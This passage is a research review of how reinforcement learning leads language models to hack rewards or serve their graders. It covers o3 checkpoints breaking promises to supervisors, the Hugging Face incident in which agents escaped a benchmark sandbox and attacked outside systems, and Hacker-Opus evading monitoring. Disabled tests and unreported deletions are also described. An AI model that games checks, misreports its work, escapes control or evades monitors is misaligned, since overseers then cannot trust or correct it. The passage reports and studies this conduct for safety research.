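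The researchers also noticed that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy made models less likely to mention their cheating in their reasoning. A model might start solving the problem properly in its reasoning, then submit a cheat. They suspect that the model has memorised the cheat without connecting it to a wider intention, which would limit how far the cheating spreads to other behaviour. They base this on a few runs.

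Small changes in a training environment can reverse the effect of other factors, such as model size. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, where some users reward harmful encouragement. They measured exploitation as how much worse the models treated those users than everyone else. Larger models exploited users less in a therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84), but more in a general advice setting (+0.81) and when users wanted agreement about politics (+0.72).

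The researchers then made the advice setting more like therapy one step at a time. When they told the model that it was a therapist, larger models no longer did worse. Larger models did better only after the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed the difference in writing style between the two groups. Apparently larger models respond more to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user who is seeking approval.

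Safety training explained much of the protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Yet Eshuijs and colleagues couldn't reliably predict a model's behaviour after training from its first answers. Three Qwen models began with no measurable exploitation, but by the end of training one was worse than much smaller models. These findings make it unsurprising that two laboratories with different models and tasks got opposite results, though the study didn't test whether cheating spreads to unrelated misconduct.

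### Training good behaviour that spreads

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good habits can spread as bad ones can. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. For example, a user might want a scientific conclusion to sound more certain than it is. They mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise standard reinforcement learning, and compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and amount of training.

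The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and medical advice. When the researchers used only health conversations, the model still improved on tests of reward hacking and deception. When they left out health and science, it still improved on health. None of these runs used synthetic documents to prepare the model, so reward alone can spread good behaviour in at least one laboratory's training.

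The good behaviour also held up fairly well under attack. Prompts that asked the model to adopt a harmful character affected it less than they affected the comparison model, while prompts that asked for better health advice helped both equally. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice damaged its answers outside medicine far less than it damaged another model's. But that model had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The count of 44 also treats small and large improvements alike, and many of the evaluations overlap in what they measure. The conversations covered a broad set of virtues, so training on them was less narrow than training on insecure code.

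Training a model on examples of good behaviour can reduce misconduct much more when the examples explain the reasons for that behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used tests in which Claude could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this material it reached about 1%.

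A different set of examples achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In these, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The decisive step in writing them was having Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The advice examples also improved behaviour on a broader automated audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test changed that audit's results much less.

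Two other findings suggest that character is involved. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a different name, as if it were no longer in its usual role. And when the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

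These successes don't yet amount to a reliable method. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same post mentions Claude and other AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's view of alignment training agrees with the weak result from Kutasov's first set of examples. It is also a useful check on OpenAI's 44 evaluations because it draws on experience with models in use, though it carries less weight as a measurement because it is one team's general judgment about its own company's models.

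Good character training also doesn't remove the reward for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in tasks that encourage it. Their improvements survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but that doesn't show whether they would survive months of coding tasks in which a faked test still earns full marks.

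## Models that learn to serve the grader

A model that spends months on coding tasks could learn dozens of separate tricks for passing tests, or it could learn one general rule, which is to work out what the grader checks and do that. On well-designed tasks this rule produces the work the designers wanted, so the results would look fine. The coin-collecting agent from the early video-game experiments learned the wrong rule even though its reward was correct.

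### Two rules, one reward

In that game, the only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves and the same score. The reward therefore did not favour the intended rule during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that going right was easier to learn.

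Even after researchers move the coin, an average score can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at dodging monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

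When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went after it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. Varying the coin's position helps because an agent that only goes right can miss the coin and earn nothing, which weakens the habit of going right. More variation was needed in a maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

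The same remedy doesn't work on a model whose rule is to do whatever the grader rewards. A designer can write a task in which the grader and the intended goal disagree, but the grader still sets the reward, so a model that follows the grader gets full marks and may outscore one that does what the designer intended.

Suppose both models earn the same reward on 98% of tasks. On the other 2% the grader is faulty, and following it earns 0.5 more, which gives an average advantage of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 per task. By the natural-gradient formula used earlier for the coding agent, a habit of following the grader that starts in 1% of attempts would spread to half of them after about 460 updates. If the designers repaired nine-tenths of the faulty tasks, this would take about 4,600 updates. If they repaired all of them, the reward would neither favour nor discourage the habit, so training would leave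 it at 1% instead of removing it.

### Seeking the reward and hacking it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means only that the model answers and acts as if something were true. The grader can be the one used in training, one that scores an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model after release.

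Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking because it describes how an agent got its score, not what guided it. The boat that circled for points hacked its reward without representing a grader. A coding model might also hack its reward by marking difficult tests as "skip" out of fixed habit, without considering who is checking. A reward-seeker with a careful grader, however, will do careful and honest work. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as dependent on context, since a model may attend closely to graders in coding tasks and hardly at all in chat.

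A reward-seeker may value a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. As long as a grader is present and its scores affect them, both kinds of model do what it rewards, and the study's measurements don't distinguish the two. They would differ once the scores stopped affecting them. A model that used the score as a means would no longer have a reason to behave well, while it is hard to say what a model that valued the score for its own sake would do, because it would have nothing left to aim at.

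There is fairly direct evidence that some models seek reward. Researchers asked a late *checkpoint* of OpenAI's o3 (a version saved partway through training) for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in some transcripts they must have taken such actions without mentioning the grader.

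A model's written reasoning is therefore an incomplete guide, and it can also be misleading. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's benchmark, in which the model wrote out a rationale in 72% of the cases of cheating, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that reasons like this is hacking its reward, but it isn't obviously trying to please anyone.

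Evidence from inside the network has a similar limitation. An Anthropic monitor that reads internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without seeking its approval, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study.

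### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Telling a model what the grader rewards and seeing whether it complies is a poor test of capable models, because they may suspect a trick. When researchers described a conflict between a grader and a user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

They therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, as Anthropic had done to teach its model about cheats. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite information. One copy's documents described OpenAI's coding grader as rewarding *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users as preferring ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy's training set contained about 9,200 documents, including news articles, style guides and academic papers, split about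 evenly between the grader's preference and the users'. The documents described only these preferences, not how any AI model behaved, so the copies had no examples of behaviour to imitate.

Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The *grader gap* is

rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where "rate" is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so for averages over many tasks the researchers used log odds, in which a rise from 95% to 99% counts about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%.

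The documents include an opposing party because describing only one party's wishes caused a problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using them. A model devoted to its users might likewise assume that they want whatever the grader wants. When the documents describe users and the grader as wanting opposite things, the model has to choose between them.

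To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it measured the user-pleasing version as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training and to the original model already favouring the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that a positive gap alone doesn't prove that reward training made a model serve its grader, so changes in the gap are more informative.

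The main experiment tested for such a change in four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose during training, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed little, so the checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to what they read. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

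The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than whether a program uses loops or comprehensions. To finish a coding task, a model needed a tool that required administrator rights, and to get those rights it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had read that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read that these preferences were swapped.

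| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made the promise and broke it. In a second test, a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. There too, the difference between copies was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

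The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot. A model that already assumed its grader rewarded only finished work would respond this way. The 9% figure isn't very reassuring, because that copy had in effect been told that the grader rewards honesty.

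Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. In the hacking version of GPT-OSS 120B, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. These results fit Redwood's earlier impression that GPT-OSS became reward-seeking more readily. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning only to edit tests would not explain the change in coding style. This is good evidence that training on one kind of cheating can make a model attend to its grader more generally.

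The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that OpenAI had not given safety training. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the copies reliably acted on them, so a gap of zero in another model could just mean that its documents were unconvincing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, both set to refuse fewer cyberattack requests than usual.

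Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

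METR concluded that the agents put most of their effort into understanding how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it or tamper with it. Press reports generally describe them as looking for the answers to the test. Stealing answers is a shortcut through the task, but these agents had largely turned their attention from the task to the scorer, as one would expect of reward-seekers.

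The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each problem in the intended way, so they did extensive research on how to falsify the records of their own work. This behaviour fits Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking because the agents acted on what they believed was scored.

Some agents, however, ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this, unless it expected the group's discoveries to improve that score. The agents may have been imitating each other or taking on the group's project as their own. In Vaid's experiments, too, coding agents copied cheats they saw teammates get away with. Because the 700 agents were in contact and could influence each other, their behaviour is not 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model's goals.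 METR's remit also excluded incidents from the models' training, so its findings can't show how the agents came to behave like this.

Other incidents have been smaller. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Anthropic has identified four incidents involving its own models, including one in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and has notified the outside parties affected. To look for more, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found only the same four incidents. Most of the transcripts came from settings with no route to the internet, so the rate of four in 481 million can't be applied to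 agents with real access.

Ordinary users complain about milder versions of the same behaviour, and were doing so well before the July incident made news. *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects some of these complaints, starting with agents that disable a failing test instead of fixing the program. The complaints illustrate what can go wrong, but they can't show how common it is, because people seldom post about an agent that did as it was told. They also can't show the cause, since an agent that disables a test may be serving an imagined grader, repeating a habit, or misreading the request.

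### Hacker-Opus

Anthropic tested whether cheating during training could produce conduct like that seen in July. In August 2026 it described Hacker-Opus, a model about as large as its Opus models. The researchers trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 of Anthropic's production training environments that they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that hasn't invested much in preventing cheating.

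Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and then went much further in tests. In simulations based on the recent incidents, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. In one simulation, it went ahead with an attack after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and stopped for ethical reasons. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat, and to give advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score or the grader's approval.

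Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests, so the training clearly changed it. The comparison alone doesn't show how much of the change came from learning to cheat and how much from the large amount of additional reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or offered no misconduct that would raise the score. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, of sabotaging research, or of trying to get reward beyond the task in hand. These results bear on whether such a model values the score for itself or as a means to something else. A model that wanted high scores in order to survive unmodified should care about what happens to it after the task, and Hacker-Opus showed no sign of this. It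 could have been hiding longer-term plans, but that seems less likely given how openly it reasoned about wanting to satisfy graders.

Hacker-Opus also differs from the model in Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, which misbehaved even when this would not have improved its score. That model seemed to have learned that it was a bad character, while Hacker-Opus seems to have learned that scores matter more than anything else. The GPT-OSS and Kimi models that discovered their own cheats were closer to Hacker-Opus, since their cheating hardly spread to other misconduct. Models may be more likely to become like Hacker-Opus if they get no documents describing cheats as wicked, though no experiment on a model of this size has varied only that factor.

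Ordinary alignment tests hardly revealed the problem, which is the most uncomfortable finding for developers. A tester who asked Hacker-Opus about its values, or watched it when nothing was being scored, would have seen a well-behaved model.

### Whether reward is what these models want

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected to the common assumption that training an agent with reward produces an agent that wants reward. As Højmark and colleagues summarise his point, a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or having any internal concept of reward.

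In training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. That computation may be about coins, walls or something people have no word for, and the agent doesn't have to observe the reward. Anyone who predicts that a trained agent will try to seize control of its reward is therefore assuming that it has learned one particular goal out of the many that would have earned the same score.

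The coin agent supports Turner's argument that training with reward doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker. It collected its 10 points over and over, yet learned to pursue neither the points nor the coin. But the argument doesn't establish how often training will produce a reward-seeker, and the coin agent is a poor guide to that because it couldn't represent a grader. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it gets its first reward, so it can already reason about what a grader will check. In training on many different tasks, that reasoning earns reward more consistently than any single trick.

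The o3 checkpoints and Hacker-Opus are strong evidence that some models learn to serve the grader. They count against the stronger view, which some readers took from the essay, that developers needn't worry about models pursuing reward. They also fit Turner's description of the mechanism quite well, since training strengthened a way of thinking that had led to rewarded answers.

Even these models don't exactly pursue the reward. The o3 checkpoint that answered 4 did so in an evaluation, with no weight update to follow, so training could not reinforce the answer. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went to great trouble over a check that did not exist. An idea of a grader guided both, much as the right-hand end of the level guided the coin agent. Predicting such a model's behaviour requires working out what it treats as being scored, which may differ from what the reward function contains.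 The behaviour may continue after training ends and the reward is switched off, because the idea remains in the weights.

### Low cheating rates

If some models serve their graders, a good result on a test for cheating becomes harder to interpret. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan released results from such a test for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case that counted as cheating. An agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

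The table lists eight of the models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from a press account, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate appears both there and in Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
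| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, and they matter to anyone choosing an agent, whatever the explanation. Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training a capable model with reward does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. A low rate also rules out the crudest kind of reward-seeker, which cheats whenever it can.

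It doesn't rule out a model that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. By the detection-and-penalty inequality described earlier, such a model has no reason to break a rule if it thinks someone is looking. Suppose it cheats in 60% of tasks that it believes nobody checks and in 1% of those it believes somebody does. If it recognises 99% of a benchmark's scenarios as tests for cheating, its measured rate will be

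0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.6%

In an invented example, a model believes that nobody checks 70% of its ordinary work, and it cheats in 42% of that work. A measured cheating rate of 1.6% would not distinguish this model from one that really tries to do what people ask. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from memorising them, but the model could still recognise that it is in a test.

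Some cheating may also go unnoticed. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. The benchmark's tasks contain planted loopholes, and a program can detect when a model uses them. A model that finds a different loophole may still appear honest.

Models have done much worse in tests on other kinds of task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. These models were older than most of those in Gray Swan's table, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have made real progress since then. But the tasks were also different, and models may cheat more on cybersecurity problems, where the goal is often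 to find a way round an obstacle.

The best evidence that a model has better aims comes from cases where serving the grader and doing the task require different actions. In one such case, from Vaid's experiments, agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so they had good reason to think cheating would be rewarded. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and always reported the faulty test. A model that followed only the visible check would have cheated. Opus may still have suspected that a second, hidden grader was testing its honesty. A model trained on enough honesty tests could come to expect them everywhere, and would then behave well for as long as it kept expecting them.

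The two-copy method could help decide between these explanations if developers applied it to the models with the lowest cheating rates. A model that really aims at the task should keep reporting the faulty test even after reading in thousands of documents that graders reward hiding it. If a model has only learned what honesty tests look like, its behaviour should change, as the late o3 checkpoint's did. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will work forever, because a sufficiently capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and treat that as another sign of a test.

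## Rewards built on bounded bodily needs

For a model that pursues a high score from its grader, a higher score is always better. A hungry animal, by contrast, stops eating when it is full, and eating more would make it worse off. Some researchers think artificial agents would be less likely to become compulsive or greedy if their rewards worked more like hunger.

### Reward as the relief of a need

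In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. The agent has an internal state, such as its blood sugar, and a target level for it. The *drive*, D, measures how far the state is from the target, and the agent earns reward for bringing it closer:

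r = β(D before − D after)

Here β only sets the scale of the rewards. It is unrelated to the β in earlier formulas, which is the penalty for leaving the starting policy.

Suppose the target is 10 units of food, the agent has 4, the drive is the squared distance from the target, and β = 1. The agent eats three helpings of 3 units each.

| Helping | State | Drive | Homeostatic reward | Linear reward |
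|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | +27 | +3 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | +9 | +3 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 | +3 |

A linear reward of one point per unit gives the same reward for the hundredth helping as for the first. The squared distance also makes the agent cautious. At a state of 4, a guaranteed helping of 3 units earns 27, while a coin toss between 6 units and nothing earns an average of 18, even though both options provide 3 units on average.

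For an agent with several needs, Keramati and Gutkin combine the deviations so that an urgent need reduces the reward for meeting a minor one. One drive function that does this is the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. If the agent is 3 units short of food and has enough water, eating 3 units earns a reward of 9. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same meal earns only about 1.1. Animals show similar effects. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

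Because the agent learns, it can also act before a need arises, which Hull's theory could not explain. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell less each day, and after eight days it hardly fell. When the cue came without the ethanol, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response.

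### Why seeking this reward keeps the agent stable

The theory's main result is that the policy with the highest discounted reward is also the policy with the smallest discounted total of drives. In the sum of rewards, every drive after the first appears twice. It appears once with a minus sign, as the drive after an action, and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ, as the drive before the next action. With β = 1, collecting the terms gives

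G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase its return only by keeping the later drives small, especially the early ones. Here are two plans for the agent that starts with 4 units of food:

| Plan | States | Return without discounting | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at once, then stay at the target | 4, 7, 10, 10, 10 | 36 | 35.1 |
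| Go hungry first, then eat | 4, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 36 | 23.9 |

Without discounting, total reward depends only on the agent's starting and final states, so the plan that nearly starves the agent scores as well as the other one. The equivalence between reward and stability therefore holds only if the discount factor γ is below 1.

The drive plays the same role as the number assigned to each state in potential-based shaping, the method that would have stopped the boat from gaining reward overall by going in circles. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions this connection. An agent that is already at its target can't gain reward overall by making itself hungry and then eating, because it loses at least as much reward by getting hungry as it gains by eating.

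Keramati and Gutkin also simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from their target without knowing which states were dangerous. None strayed more than 61 units from the target in 1,500 steps. But each action moved the state by just one unit, so an agent could always turn back, which it could not do in a world where one mistake can be fatal.

The original model also left the internal state unchanged when the agent did nothing, so an agent could reach its target once and never act again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the state drift continuously, as a body's does when it uses up food. The paper shows that the equivalence still holds, and its simulated agent learned both how its body worked and how to sustain itself.

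### How drugs and rich food capture the system

An animal has to judge how a food will affect its body before digesting it, and it does so partly by taste. If taste misleads it, seeking reward no longer keeps its body stable. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this is why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. They model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward, and their simulated agent overate and settled above its target. In the example above, a bonus of 10 per helping would make the third helping worth +1 instead of −9. A designer who added an ordinary bonus to a homeostatic reward would run the same risk of overconsumption.

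In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) model each dose of cocaine as quickly raising an internal variable, which then falls as the body eliminates the drug. They tentatively link this variable to dopamine activity in the brain's striatum. While the variable is below its target, another dose brings relief and therefore earns reward. But each dose also raises the target a little, and abstinence lowers it only slowly.

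The moving target explains why rats that could take cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and steady, whereas rats with six hours a day gradually came to take about three times as much. Suppose each hour of access raises the target by 0.7 and each hour without access lowers it by 0.1, but never below its original level.

| Daily access | Rise during access | Possible fall during the rest of the day | Net change per day |
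|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.7 | 2.3 | None |
| 3 hours | 2.1 | 2.1 | None |
| 6 hours | 4.2 | 1.8 | +2.4 |

These rates are invented, but they give a threshold of three hours, as in the researchers' simulations. Rats do appear to have such a threshold. Once the target rises, the animal also needs more cocaine per hour to stay at it, because the body eliminates a roughly constant fraction of the cocaine present.

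When each dose came with an electric shock, both groups of rats quickly took less. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, but the one-hour rats had still not returned to theirs after three sessions. In the model, an animal with a higher target has a stronger need, so it soon tries the lever again and discovers that the shocks have stopped.

In Redish's model the drug corrupts learning, but in Keramati and colleagues' model the agent learns and plans correctly, and the drug changes what it needs. They tested their model on 21 rats that were taking cocaine by cutting the dose without warning from 1 mg to 0.125 mg. The rats pressed the lever in a short burst before settling into a new rhythm, as the model predicted and earlier models had not. This is good evidence that rats regulate their intake around some level, but it doesn't directly test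 whether that level rises with use. The main evidence for such a rise is the escalation that the model was built to explain.

An artificial agent with fixed targets can't drift in this way. An agent that is allowed to adjust its own targets could.

### Many needs instead of one score

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) recommends giving agents many objectives, each with some limit on its value. Bodily needs and most safety objectives would have a target range, with penalties for being above or below it. Open-ended objectives such as earning money have no natural upper limit, so each further unit would add less reward than the one before.

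Suppose an agent can collect 20 units in total of food and water, and the target for each is 10. A linear reward gives 20 points for 10 units of each, and also for 20 units of food and no water. If the agent instead receives a penalty equal to the sum of the squared deviations from the targets, the penalty is 0 for the balanced choice and 200 for the lopsided one. Extra food cannot make up for the missing water, because food can at best reduce its own part of the penalty to zero.

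Diminishing returns protect the neglected objective less well. If gold and silver each earn the logarithm of one plus the amount collected, 10 of each earns the same as 120 of gold and no silver. An agent that neglects silver needs much more gold to make up for it, but can still do so if enough gold is available. If gold earned one point per coin, 200 coins would make up for going without food and water altogether.

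To prevent this, Pihlakas would treat safety objectives as soft constraints. An agent could trade small violations against other goals, but as a violation grew, avoiding it would soon outweigh everything else. Hamidi and Deacon take a stricter view of animal drives, arguing that because bodily variables have lethal limits, a drive works more like a condition the animal has to meet than a quantity to maximise.

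### What trained agents did in the gridworlds

Pihlakas built a set of small worlds to test whether agents can learn this kind of moderation. Each is a grid with 5 by 5 usable squares and contains food, drink, gold, silver, dangerous squares or wandering predators, depending on the test. The agent can sense its levels of food and drink, and loses points when either is too low or too high.

Pihlakas trained each of three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) for about a million steps per test, with 100 repetitions, then tested them on new layouts for 400 steps at a time. The table gives each algorithm's best average score across three network designs, along with the scores of a random agent and one that followed hand-written rules.

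| World | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with target ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −182.58 | −183.18 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
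| Food that regrows if some is left | 9.04 | 1.91 | 4.67 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| One food square for two agents | −87.45 | −81.79 | −88.87 | −88.99 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN was nearly perfect when more food was always better, but did no better than chance once food had a target range. The hand-written rules show that a good score was possible. A homeostatic score evidently doesn't produce moderate behaviour unless the algorithm can learn from it, and a million steps may have been too few. Keeping the same layout for training and testing helped DQN only a little, raising its best score for food with a target range to −72.91. The averages combine penalties for too little and too much food, so they don't show whether the agents starved or overate.

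GPT-4o mini's weights stayed fixed, and it had only one practice run and one test run per world, so its scores are rough. Its failure with target ranges resembles the runaway consumption that small language models showed in the BioBlue games. It did fairly well at sharing the single food square, but that world had no penalty for overeating.

When the food could regrow, the random agent beat all the others because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread across the map. The hand-written agent had the lowest score even though it limited its own eating, so stopping when it has had enough does not by itself make an agent look after a shared or renewable supply.

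Pihlakas also found that DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials but failed badly in the other 5%, which would be a serious problem in a deployed system.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

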